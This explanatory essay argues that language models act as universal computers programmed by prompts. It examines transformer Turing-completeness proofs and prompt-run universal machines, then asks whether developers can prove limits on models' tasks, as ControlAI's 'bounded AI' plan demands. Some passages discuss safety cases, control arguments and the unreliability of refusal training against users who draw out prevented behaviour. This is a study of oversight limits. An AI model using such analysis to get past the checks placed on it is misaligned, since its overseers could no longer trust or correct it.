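# Instruction-following language models as programmable computers, and what follows for limiting their tasks

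## The claim that a prompt is a program

A chess engine is a program with one task. It takes a board position and returns a move, and no position will make it do anything else. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes its task from the text a user types. The same model can translate a letter, plan a holiday, play chess and write the code for a chess engine, and its developer did not build a separate component for any of these tasks.

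A chess engine is like a program, while a language model is like the computer that runs programs. The model has no task of its own and carries out whatever instructions it receives, so its prompt plays the part of the program. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can predict what every program will do. If prompts are programs, the same limit would seem to apply to a developer who promises that a model will stick to certain tasks. Whether it does is a technical question, and stating it properly takes a few ideas from the theory of computation.

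### Machines that run other machines

Alan Turing gave the standard definition of a computation in 1936. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to write, which direction to move, and which state to enter next, given the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine follows its table until it reaches a halting state, which may never happen. For every program in a modern language, there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing, only more slowly.

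One table does one job: a table for addition adds. But a table is a finite piece of text, so it can itself sit on a tape, and Turing used this to design a universal machine, one fixed machine that can carry out any computation when it receives a description of it. Write ⟨M⟩ for the description of a machine M, and x for M's input. The universal machine U then satisfies

U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x), for every machine M and every input x,

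and where M would run forever on x, so does U. The table of U never changes. All the variety comes in through the tape.

Programmers know the same idea as an interpreter, a program that reads another program and carries out its steps. The Python interpreter is one fixed piece of software that will run any Python script. The stored-program computer of the 1940s applied the idea to hardware. It holds instructions and data in one memory, so changing the machine's job means writing new numbers into memory instead of rewiring it. As a result, nothing about a number in memory marks it as an instruction, and it becomes one when the processor executes it.

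Two more terms will be important later. A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Strictly speaking, no physical computer qualifies, because its memory is finite. A yes-or-no question is decidable if some procedure answers it correctly in every case in finite time. "Does this program's text contain the word *delete*?" is decidable, because one can search the text. Turing proved that "Will this program ever stop?" is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program and every input. The question can still be answered for some programs, such as one that prints the numbers from one to ten and exits.

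Whether a program stops is a semantic property, meaning that it depends on what the program does rather than how its text is written. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of stopping to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

### How a language model gets its task

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At its core is a neural network with a very large set of fixed numbers, its weights. Given the tokens so far, t₁ to tₙ, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

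p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ).

The surrounding software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The context window is the fixed maximum amount of text the network can read at one step. Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text works as scratch paper because every token the model writes becomes part of what it reads at the next step.

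No part of this loop is specific to a task. The developer first trains the network to predict a huge quantity of text, then trains it further on instructions paired with good responses. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Suppose a user types "Sort these numbers: 7, 2, 9". The model answers 2, 7, 9. If the user changes "Sort" to "Add", it answers 18. Changing one word has changed the function the model computes, though the weights and the numbers are the same. This looks much like U(⟨M⟩, x), with the instruction in place of ⟨M⟩ and the numbers in place of x. The model also closely resembles a stored-program computer, since instruction and data reach the network in a single sequence of tokens.

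### The argument in five premises

Laid out step by step, the argument from this likeness to the limits of control runs as follows.

1. The model accepts arbitrary instructions.
2. It therefore works like a universal machine: the weights correspond to the fixed table, and the prompt to the description of the machine to be run.
3. Permitting a model some tasks is then like permitting a computer some programs.
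4. Whether a program stays within a rule about its behaviour is undecidable in general.
5. So a developer cannot specify the permitted tasks and demonstrate in advance that the model keeps to them.

The fifth step is the conclusion, though people who argue about AI policy often start from it. The steps above it rest on different kinds of evidence, and some are stronger than others.

Premise 1 is a claim about how developers build models today. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI testing, explains why the list of tasks has no obvious end. Developers shape a system through training rather than adding capabilities one by one, so they do not know what it can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then". This supports the premise as a description of current practice, but only experiments can settle whether someone could train a useful model that accepts only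 some instructions. Accepting an instruction is also different from carrying it out correctly. A model will attempt nearly anything and get some of it wrong, whereas U by definition makes no mistakes.

A proof supports the second premise for an idealised model. One fixed transformer (the network design that most current language models use) can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt and its chain of thought can grow as long as the computation requires. Real models have a finite context window, so how far the premise holds for them depends largely on what can replace the missing memory. It also depends on how closely an English request behaves like a line of code, since the request may be vague and the model may interpret it differently on two occasions.

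People restrict computers all the time, which is surprising given premise 3. A company can set up its laptops to run only software on an approved list, without having to solve the halting problem. If limiting a model is like limiting a computer, it is useful to look at how administrators restrict computers, and then at whether the same methods work for a machine whose programs are sentences.

Premise 4 is a theorem, but the phrase "in general" makes its relevance to developers doubtful. The theorem concerns a procedure that must judge every program correctly, including programs that can use unlimited memory and time. A developer has one model on finite hardware, can cut off any run that takes too long, and might accept a small error rate.

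Some writers claim that these concessions do not help. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete even when some error is tolerable, and concludes that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical". It is a rough preprint and weak support for so broad a claim. Its result also differs in kind from premise 4, because a coNP-complete problem is decidable. Computer scientists know of no method that solves such problems quickly in the worst case, but worst cases may or may not occur in practice.

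The conclusion can also be tested directly, by looking at what developers manage to demonstrate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state might assure its rivals that its AI systems will not help to overpower them, and finds both obvious methods difficult. The first is to guarantee that the systems lack the dangerous capability. But such capabilities may arise as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to actively remove or suppress them, and constraints broad enough to do this might also block beneficial scientific work. The second is to leave the capability in place and train the model to refuse. According to the paper, reliable refusal is an unsolved technical problem, and users have repeatedly drawn out behaviour that developers meant to prevent. This evidence describes the current state of engineering and does not rely on undecidability, so these difficulties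 could ease in a way that limits set by a theorem could not.

### A demand for proof in advance

The argument matters more because ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks developers for such a demonstration. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes measures meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence for twenty years, and one of its conditions is "no unbounded AIs". In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, the futurist David Wood (2024) lists the headlines of the plan's first phase, and the one for this condition is "Only allow the deployment of AI systems with a valid safety justification".

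In *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview that the Future of Life Institute published on 25 October 2024, Miotti, the plan's lead author, said that before deploying an AI system, its developer should be able to state what it will and will not be able to do under given circumstances. He compared AI with bridges and nuclear power plants. Engineers calculate the load a bridge will bear before they build it, but AI developers, he complained, often do not know what a system can do before training ends, and may still be finding new capabilities a year later. The LessWrong essay *Bounded AI might be viable* gives a more formal version. It calls an AI unbounded if nobody can give justified upper bounds on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe.

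Miotti gave two examples of systems that pass. One is a neural network that looks for cancer in scans. Its developer trained it only on scans and gave it no means of running code, so the developer can be confident that it will not hack other systems. The other is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and outputs nothing else. In both cases, as with the chess engine, much of the assurance comes from the form of the inputs and outputs. The form of a language model's output provides no such assurance, because text can be a recipe, a computer program or a letter to the bank.

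He also suggested that a general model might pass if its developer could guarantee that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not inferred any from the rest of the data. Premise 2 raises a problem for this defence, because a universal machine needs no built-in knowledge of a task when the description on the tape supplies it. To the extent that a language model works the same way, a user could paste the missing chemistry into the prompt, so a training set without chemistry would be weaker evidence than it seems that the model cannot do chemistry. How much a real model can learn from a prompt is an empirical question, and a developer who relied on this defence would have to measure it.

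Miotti, however, said of AlphaFold that one hundred per cent certainty is always hard and that a very confident estimate will do. Premise 4 is about procedures that are never wrong, so it does not directly apply to a demand for high confidence.

ControlAI has since reworded the demand. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a ControlAI campaign that began in March 2025 according to a copy of the group's campaigns page on Longterm Wiki, would require companies to "demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it". This condition is about which capabilities a system will use, whereas Miotti's original one was about what it is able to do. They differ less than the wording suggests, since in the interview Miotti was already willing to accept a demonstration that a fully general system will not produce, say, instructions for biological weapons. But the new wording still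 affects what kind of evidence a company could offer.

Engineers in other industries present such evidence as a safety case. The World Economic Forum (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A chess engine has a given application, but someone would have to write down a general language model's application first, which is impossible according to premise 5.

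Researchers have nonetheless worked out what a safety case for AI might contain. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes an "inability argument", which aims to show that a system could not cause unacceptable outcomes even with every restriction removed. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists strategies that users or the system itself could use to do serious harm. It then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at them. The argument holds only if fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has, the system stays incapable as it learns or changes during deployment, and the red team is about as good as the users and the system at thinking up harmful strategies.

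That last requirement is hard to meet when every user can write a new prompt. But the procedure only requires evidence about one model, not a verdict on all possible programs, and that evidence may be good or bad. A more serious limitation is that an inability argument works only for models too weak to be dangerous, so it is least useful for the strongest ones.

The 2025 wording also allows for what *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls a "control argument", in which the developer admits that the system could do serious harm and shows that restrictions keep it from doing so. The same paper cites training that enforces refusal "across tested scenarios" as evidence of limits inside the model. Testers can try only some of the possible prompts, so this evidence covers only those prompts unless the developer can also explain why untried ones would give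 the same result.

Little criticism of the "unbounded" condition has been published. The closest is *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (2025), Gideon Daniel Giftson T's entry in a policy sprint at Apart Research, which finds the plan's definitions vague and holds that its policies on the capabilities of AI systems "lack technical soundness". A hackathon entry carries little authority, but the complaint about definitions is fair, since a bound has to apply to something a regulator can name. Giftson T proposes a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, not a looser rule. Wood, who calls the plan's list as good a starting point as any he has seen, worries that a modification that looks harmless could produce a dangerous capability, because how new capabilities emerge from simpler systems is still poorly understood.

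In the comments on the announcement of *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that another condition, the ban on AIs that improve other AIs, was either too unpopular to put into practice or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. The reader answered that this covers nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT. The word "unbounded" raises a similar worry. If the five-premise argument is sound, no general language model could ever meet the condition, and an apparent safety standard would in effect ban the whole class. Miotti thinks developers could in principle bound general systems, perhaps with the exception of full superintelligence, but have not yet done so. He therefore accepts premise 5 as a description of current practice, but not as a necessary truth.

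Others who share ControlAI's aim prefer not to depend on the answer. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre writes that limiting the capabilities of complex, unpredictable software all over the world "seems like a virtually impossible problem". He instead proposes hard caps on computing power, one on the total that goes into a neural network and one on the rate at which a system may run. Regulators could enforce these caps without knowing what any prompt will make a model do. Aguirre concedes that some powerful and dangerous systems might still stay below the caps.

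## How a prompt makes one fixed transformer compute any function

Older proofs that transformers are Turing-complete do not involve prompts. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) presented the result, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gave the full proof. It shows that for every Turing machine M, the class of all transformers contains a network, Trans_M, that does what M does, but a different machine requires a different network.

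This is because the weights of Trans_M contain M's rule table. A transformer processes its text in a fixed number of rounds, called layers, and three layers of Trans_M carry out each step of M. One applies the rules: given the current state and symbol, it returns the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Another works out which square the head will be on, and the last finds the symbol there. The network represents a state as a row of zeros with a single 1 in that state's slot, so it needs a slot for every state. The vectors inside Trans_M have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| is the number of M's states and |Σ| the number of its symbols. With four symbols, that is 47 entries for ten states and 227 for a hundred.

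Like the chess engine, each of these networks has one task, and another task requires building another network. So the older result shows that transformers are good for building single-task machines, but it doesn't support the idea that a prompt is a program.

### One network, many prompts

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved the result that premise 2 needs. There is one finite transformer Γ such that, for every computable function φ, there is a finite prompt π_φ such that, for every input x on which φ has a value,

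readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(x))) = φ(x).

Inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s. The routine "tokenize" translates the input into Γ's tokens, and the dot appends them to the prompt. Then generate_Γ runs the usual loop until the network produces a stop token, and "readout" extracts the answer from the text. "Tokenize" and "readout" are the same for every function.

The equation has the same form as the one for the universal machine, U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x), with the prompt in place of the machine's description. What separates it from the older result is the order of "there is" and "for every":

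Pérez and colleagues: for every φ there is a Γ such that, for every x, …

Qiu and colleagues: there is a Γ such that, for every φ, there is a π_φ such that, for every x, …

Γ comes first in the theorem's statement, so one network has to serve for every function. Allowing a different network for each function would give a much weaker result. Similarly, π_φ comes before x, so one prompt has to work for every input, including inputs far longer than the prompt. If the prompt came after x, each input could have its own prompt, which could simply contain the answer. A network that copied out the end of its prompt would then satisfy the theorem.

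The existence of such a network already follows from the 2019 theorem. A universal Turing machine is itself a Turing machine, so some transformer imitates it, and that transformer can run any program it receives as input. Qiu and colleagues point this out, but building the network that way would be cumbersome. They wanted one simple enough to show how the prompt controls it and what resources the computation takes.

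### A machine whose programs fit in a prompt

A Turing machine can have any number of states and tapes, but Γ has a fixed set of tokens, so a prompt cannot describe every Turing machine by giving each state its own token. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a machine with no named states, which they call a two-tape Post–Turing machine. Its program is a list of instructions numbered from 0.

The machine has two tapes, A and B, endless in both directions, with a 0 or a 1 in every cell and one head on each tape. There are seven types of instruction. AL and AR move the head of tape A one cell to the left or right. A0 and A1 write a 0 or a 1 in the cell under the head. A?k tests that cell and jumps to instruction k if it holds a 1, while A!k jumps if it holds a 0. When a test fails, the machine goes on to the next instruction. Tape B has the same six instructions, and the seventh type, #, halts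 the machine. These instructions are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can.

An empty cell holds 0, so the machine cannot distinguish a 0 in the input from the blank tape beyond it. An encoding that Claude Shannon published in 1956 solves this. Each 0 of the input becomes 10 and each 1 becomes 11, so the input 011 goes onto the tape as 101111. The first digit of each pair marks that a bit is present, and the second is the bit itself. The pair 00 never occurs in the data, so it can stand for a blank. When the machine starts, the encoded input is on tape A with the head on its leftmost cell, cell 0. When the machine halts, the output is what tape A holds from cell 0 onwards, in the same encoding.

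Take a program that inverts one bit, turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0:

AR, A?4, A1, A?5, A0, #

Only the second digit of the pair has to change, so instruction 0 moves the head onto it and instruction 1 tests it. If it is a 1, the machine jumps to instruction 4, which writes a 0, and then halts at instruction 5. If it is a 0, the machine goes on to instruction 2, which writes a 1. It must then skip instruction 4, which would undo the change, but it has no unconditional jump. Instruction 3 therefore tests the cell that has just received a 1, so the test always succeeds and the machine jumps to instruction 5.

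### The program as text

Γ has 23 tokens in all. Moves, writes and the halt instruction take one token each. A jump could lead to any instruction number, and a token for every number would again make the set of tokens infinite, so the prompt gives the distance as a row of plus or minus signs. A?4 at position 1 jumps three places forward and becomes A? + + + @, where @ closes the jump. A backward jump has minus signs instead. With "start" and "end" standing for the two markers around the program, the whole prompt for inverting a bit is

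start AR A? + + + @ A1 A? + + @ A0 # end

That is fifteen tokens. The input follows, and Qiu and colleagues encode it in an odd way: as a record of moves and writes, as if the machine had just put the input on the tape itself. The input 0 becomes

AR AR AL AL A1 = − − − − − @

In this imaginary history, the head moves two cells to the right, comes back over cell 1 without writing, and writes a 1 in cell 0. This leaves 10 on the tape, which is the code for 0. After these five steps, the machine would execute instruction 5 next, so the tokens from the equals sign onwards represent a pretend jump five places back to instruction 0. For the input 1, the history contains one more write and the jump has one more minus sign.

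The program and the history use the same tokens. AR is an instruction to move when it appears in the program, and a record of a completed move when it appears in the history. Γ distinguishes the two only by whether the token comes before or after the "end" marker, and it is built to do so without exception.

### Both inputs, step by step

From here on, Γ continues the history. For a move or a write, it repeats the instruction's token. If a test fails, it writes a slash. If a test succeeds, it writes an equals sign followed by the jump distance, which it copies from the prompt. At the halt instruction, it writes a colon, the decoded output and the "end" marker, which is also the stop token.

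| Instruction | Input 0 (tape 10) | Input 1 (tape 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AR | Head moves to cell 1. Γ writes AR | Head moves to cell 1. Γ writes AR |
| 1: A?4 | Cell holds 0, no jump. Γ writes / | Cell holds 1, jump to 4. Γ writes = + + + @ |
| 2: A1 | Cell becomes 1. Γ writes A1 | Skipped |
| 3: A?5 | Cell holds 1, jump to 5. Γ writes = + + @ | Skipped |
| 4: A0 | Skipped | Cell becomes 0. Γ writes A0 |
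| 5: # | Tape 11 decodes to 1. Γ writes : 1 end | Tape 10 decodes to 0. Γ writes : 0 end |

The complete chain of thought is `AR / A1 = + + @ : 1 end` for the input 0 and `AR = + + + @ A0 : 0 end` for the input 1. The readout routine keeps what is between the colon and `end`. Changing the prompt makes the same network do something else. For example, the three-token prompt `start # end` makes it return any input unchanged, because the machine halts immediately with the input still on its tape.

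### How attention rebuilds the tape

Γ has no tape, and its only memory of the machine is the text. Before each new token, it has to work out from the text which cell the head is on, what that cell holds and which instruction comes next. It does this with attention, in which a transformer scores how well each earlier token matches the current one and takes an average over them. Γ uses hard attention, which includes only the tokens with the highest score in the average.

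The position of the head is the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left. Attention cannot add these up directly, because it produces averages. If the text so far has i + 1 tokens and the moves sum to s, attention gives s/(i + 1), which changes as the text grows even if the head stays still. So Γ also computes 1/(i + 1), by measuring what fraction of the text the single "start" token makes up. It then rescales the pair of numbers to length one, an operation known as layer normalisation, and the factor i + 1 cancels:

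u = (s, 1) / √(s² + 1)

This vector depends only on s, so it is identical at any two points in the text where the head was on the same cell, and the dot product of the two copies is exactly 1. The dot product is less than 1 when the cells are different.

To read a cell, Γ searches the history for a write whose vector matches the current one. If the machine has written to the cell several times, only the latest write counts, so Γ subtracts a small penalty from each score, with a smaller penalty for later tokens. The penalty is large enough to decide between two writes to the right cell, but too small to let a write to the wrong cell outscore them. If no write matches, the machine has never written to that cell, and the cell holds 0.

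In the example with input 0, Γ reaches the test at instruction 1 after the head has moved two cells right, two left and one right, so s = 1 and u is about (0.71, 0.71). The history contains one write, the A1 from the input, made when the head was on cell 0 and u was (0, 1). The dot product is 0.71, which is not a match, so Γ treats the cell as 0 and writes a slash. Two tokens later, Γ reaches the test at instruction 3. The history now also contains the A1 that Γ just wrote on cell 1, so the dot product is 1 and the test succeeds.

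Γ finds the number of the next instruction by the same kind of sum. Each move, write, failed test or plus sign adds one, and each minus sign subtracts one. For the input 0, the input's history adds five and the pretend jump subtracts five. AR then brings the sum to 1, the slash to 2, A1 to 3 and the two plus signs to 5, the number of the halt instruction. Γ numbers the instructions in the prompt by counting them and looks up the one whose number matches the sum.

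The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this as the basic idea behind such proofs: the transformer sums the machine's past moves to find the head's position, finds the last time the head was on that square, and reads what the machine wrote then. The older networks did this too, but Trans_M had the machine's rules in its weights, while Γ gets them from the prompt.

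### What the computation costs

If a Turing machine with any number of tapes computes a function in t steps, Γ needs O(t log t) tokens of chain of thought, meaning at most t log t times a constant that depends on the function but not on the input. Ignoring that constant, a computation of a million steps takes about twenty million tokens. The factor log t comes from a theorem of Hennie and Stearns (1966) on simulating many tapes with two. If the original machine has only two tapes, O(t) tokens are enough. The class of all transformers needs only O(t) tokens for any number of tapes, because it contains networks for every number. Using one network for every function is therefore only slightly less efficient by this measure.

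The constant can be large, however. Qiu and colleagues convert a two-tape Turing machine with K working states into a program of 27K + 1 instructions. Since the distance of a jump is written as a row of plus or minus signs, a jump across a hundred states takes about 2,700 tokens, and the network has to run once for each token. Γ is impractical for computing, and its designers did not build it for that, although they have published a working version in Python.

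Γ also needs more numerical precision as the text gets longer, because the score of a near miss can come closer to the score of a true match. If the text has I tokens, the gap between the scores can shrink in proportion to 1/I⁵, so telling them apart takes a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of I, which is O(log(n + t)). Doubling the length of the run adds only a small, fixed number of bits, but no fixed precision is enough for every run. The context window has to grow as well, because Γ rereads its whole history for every token. How much these two requirements weaken the comparison with a real model depends on what can substitute for the missing memory.

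### Why Γ cannot be cheating

Neither Γ's weights nor, in general, the prompt can store all the answers in advance. Γ has a finite number of weights, each with a finite number of bits, so it cannot have memorised all of the infinitely many computable functions. A function such as addition has infinitely many possible inputs, so a finite prompt fixed before the input arrives cannot list all the results.

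Qiu and colleagues limit the running time of the two routines at either end. The "tokenize" routine runs in time proportional to the length of the input, and "readout" in time proportional to the length of the output. Without these limits, either routine could do the computing, and the network might only pass the text along. Some functions provably take longer than the limits allow, so for those functions at least, Γ has to do the computing.

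The prompt therefore has to contain a method for Γ to carry out. Γ is an extreme case of Miotti's model without chemistry in its training data. It has no training data at all, yet it can compute any computable function in chemistry if the user knows the method and can write it into the prompt.

### Why the network has to write as it goes

None of this works if Γ has to answer immediately. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, essentially all known results on transformers without chain of thought limit them to a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if logic circuits can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some polynomial in the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which returns 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. NOT takes one input, and the others can take any number.

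The proofs replace each layer of the transformer with a small circuit, which needs MAJORITY gates because attention averages many numbers. Since the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. A longer input makes it wider but no deeper, so a transformer that answers immediately can do many steps in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Running a program often requires a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. Even in the one-bit example, instruction 3 tests a cell that instruction 2 has just changed, and a long program may contain millions of such steps. Writing a token and reading it back gives the network another pass through its layers, so a longer text allows a longer sequence of steps.

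Every problem in TC⁰ is solvable in polynomial time, and some computable problems provably are not, so no prompt could make a transformer within TC⁰ solve those problems without writing intermediate text. This holds even if TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which most theorists doubt but nobody has disproved.

How much text the network needs to generate depends on the problem. The survey reports that when precision grows as the logarithm of the input's length, as in Γ, a chain of thought of logarithmic length leaves transformers inside TC⁰. A chain of polynomial length lets them solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, and with no limit on its length they can simulate any Turing machine. These results make somewhat different assumptions about attention, but the overall pattern is that longer chains let transformers solve more problems.

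Qiu and colleagues make chain of thought sound even more necessary by citing a 2020 result by Michael Hahn that transformers without it cannot compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s). This result depends on the kind of transformer. Parity is in TC⁰, and the survey reports that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their vectors may grow with the input. The TC⁰ ceiling is a safer reason to conclude that chain of thought is needed.

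In these proofs, "chain of thought" covers any text that the model writes and then reads back, including an ordinary answer of several sentences. Restricting a model to a single output token, such as "yes" or "no", would limit it to TC⁰, but hiding or forbidding a separate reasoning stage would not. The single-token restriction would guarantee that no prompt could make the model a universal machine, but it would also rule out most of what people use language models for.

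### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Qiu and colleagues designed the weights of Γ so that each layer performs a known step in imitating the machine, whereas a real model's weights come from training on text. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but Qiu and colleagues state that this does not imply a transformer would learn them. Whether training can produce such an interpreter has to be tested by experiment, and *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes one attempt.

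Hard attention is another idealisation, since real models use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine, so this idealisation matters less than it did.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that an untrained transformer with random weights can, with probability one, imitate any transformer that has the same number of layers and attention heads (the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer), provided the random transformer's vectors are wide enough. The "program" in their result is the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer, and a prompt cannot change that table. The required width is also a serious obstacle. With H heads and L layers, where H is at least 2, any construction that reproduces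 the imitated network's attention patterns needs vectors with more than H^(L/2) entries, which is about three million for twelve heads and twelve layers. This universality therefore differs from the kind in premise 2, and it gives little reason to think that a trained model will run whatever program a user types.

By contrast, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that, under conditions they call reasonable, a single transformer trained by a randomised algorithm is, with probability one, not Turing-complete, even if its precision is infinite. This is compatible with the existence of Γ, because training can almost surely miss a set of weights that exists. The result also matters less to a developer than it might seem, because Turing-completeness requires every program to run correctly at every length, which even a laptop cannot do.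 A trained model could fall short of that standard and still carry out any program of moderate size that a user might put in a prompt. To recover full Turing-completeness, Qiao and colleagues place the transformer inside an agent, a larger system with separate modules for memory and for executing the transformer's decisions.

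## Running a universal machine on existing models, and the part played by memory

Qiu and colleagues designed the weights of Γ by hand, but premise 2 is about models that companies have trained on text. Dale Schuurmans, a computer scientist at Google and the University of Alberta, wrote prompts that make two such models carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine. He did this alone in 2023 and with two colleagues in 2024, without changing any weights either time.

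Both demonstrations use U₁₅,₂, a universal machine that Neary and Woods published in 2009. It is one of the smallest known, with 15 states, named A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. Its rule table has 30 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves right and goes to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in A. As with any universal machine, the program goes on the tape. If a language model can apply these entries without error and something else supplies the tape, the two together can run any program.

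### The model as a processor

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same reply to the same text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. No finite automaton is universal. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) therefore connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory. He arranged the two like a stored-program computer, with the model as the processor and the external memory, which holds pieces of text under names, as the RAM.

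A memory slot named "op" contains the prompt for the current instruction. In each cycle, software outside the model fetches this prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The software then searches the reply for assignments, stores the assigned values in memory and starts the next cycle. The computation ends when "op" contains the word "halt".

There is one prompt for each state of U₁₅,₂. Almost all of it consists of worked examples, the same for every state, that show how to evaluate a condition. The part specific to the state gives a default reply and a second reply to use if the symbol under the head is 1. The software has already inserted the symbol, so the model sees either "if 0==1" or "if 1==1". In state A with a 0 under the head, the condition is false and the correct reply is the default:

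`op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`

The software interprets this as a command to make B the next instruction, write a 0 in the current cell and move the head one cell to the right.

State F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 different prompts to check instead of 30. Schuurmans sent all of them to the model at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and every reply was correct. Thirteen of the 29 cases also appear as worked examples in the prompt, so for those the model only had to copy.

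The behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and even this one did not handle "if … then … else" conditions reliably. Another universal machine, with 6 states and 4 symbols, needs three conditions for each state, and he could get it to work only by adding extra states. These difficulties date from early 2023, and he expected better models to reduce them.

The model does little of the computing here, and a better model would not change that. The external memory is the Turing machine's tape, and the outside software reads it, writes on it and moves the head. The model only supplies the rule table, and a list of 29 prompts and replies could replace it. The experiment shows that an existing model can act as the processor of a universal computer, but the computer is universal only because of its external memory.

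### Text generation as a Lag system

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) consider the outside software a weakness of the 2023 result because the software does part of the computing. They removed it and used only text generation, changing how it handles text longer than the context window.

Normally a model reads the end of the text and adds its next token directly after it. In the modified version, the window starts at the beginning of the text. The model reads the first few symbols and adds its output to the far end, and then the window moves forward by one symbol. This is an odd way to use a language model, since it is trained to predict the token right after the window, but it allows a model with a small window to process a text of any length.

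Text generation of this kind is a Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang defined in 1963. A Lag system has a string of symbols and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies what to add to the end of the string when the string begins with certain symbols. At every step, the system applies the matching rule and then deletes the first symbol. Suppose the only rule is to add a copy of the first symbol. The string CAT then changes as follows:

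CAT → ATC → TCA → CAT

The string rotates, so each symbol comes to the front in turn. Deleting a symbol loses nothing because the system has already added a copy to the end. The string can therefore serve as memory, even though the system reads only the front.

To compute something, the rules have to change some symbols while copying them. Suppose the system reads two symbols at a time, and an asterisk marks the position of a Turing machine's head. If neither symbol has the asterisk, the system copies the first one. If the second symbol has it, the system copies the first and adds an asterisk. If the first symbol has it, the system copies that symbol without the asterisk. Starting from A B C* D, this gives

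A B C* D → B C* D A → C* D A B* → D A B* C → A B* C D

After one full rotation, the head has moved one place to the left, from C to B.

Moving the head to the right is much harder. The copy of a symbol can depend only on that symbol and its right-hand neighbour, so information travels only leftwards. To reach the cell on the head's right, marks have to travel left nearly all the way round the string. One mark circulates quickly and another slowly, which Schuurmans and colleagues compare to the second hand and minute hand of a clock, and the slow one shows when that cell has been found. On a string of n symbols, simulating a left move takes 2n steps and simulating a right move takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With a hundred symbols, that is 200 steps to go left and 980,400 to go right.

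To translate U₁₅,₂ into a Lag system, Schuurmans and colleagues use symbols that each combine a tape symbol, a state (if the head is there) and a mark. The result has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, and every rule reads two symbols. 2,011 of the rules add one symbol to the string. The other 16 add two, and they apply when the head moves past the end of the tape used so far. Each step also deletes a symbol, so only these 16 rules make the string longer. Without them, the system would be limited to the memory its starting string provides and would not be universal.

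### What was tested and what was inferred

The second demonstration used gemini-1.5-pro-001, a publicly available Google model. Schuurmans and colleagues put the whole list of rules in a system prompt, a text that stays in front of everything else the model reads. Each call to the model consists of this prompt followed by the next two symbols of the string. They tested all 2,027 rules with greedy decoding and fixed random seeds, and the model gave the correct output each time.

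These tests checked single rules, and the claim about runs of unlimited length is inferred from them. At every step of every run, the model receives the system prompt and one of the 2,027 pairs of symbols that were tested. If it always replies as it did in the tests, no run can go wrong.

The inference is valid, but it depends on identical inputs always producing identical replies. In practice, replies can differ slightly even at temperature zero, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order from one call to the next. There are so many steps that if one call in a million went wrong, a single move to the right on a string of a hundred symbols would have only about a 38 per cent chance of finishing without an error.

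Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as "unaided", which is fair with respect to the rules. The remaining software moves the window, attaches the system prompt and stops at a halt symbol. But it also stores the string, and the system is universal only if this storage is unlimited, like the external memory in the 2023 work.

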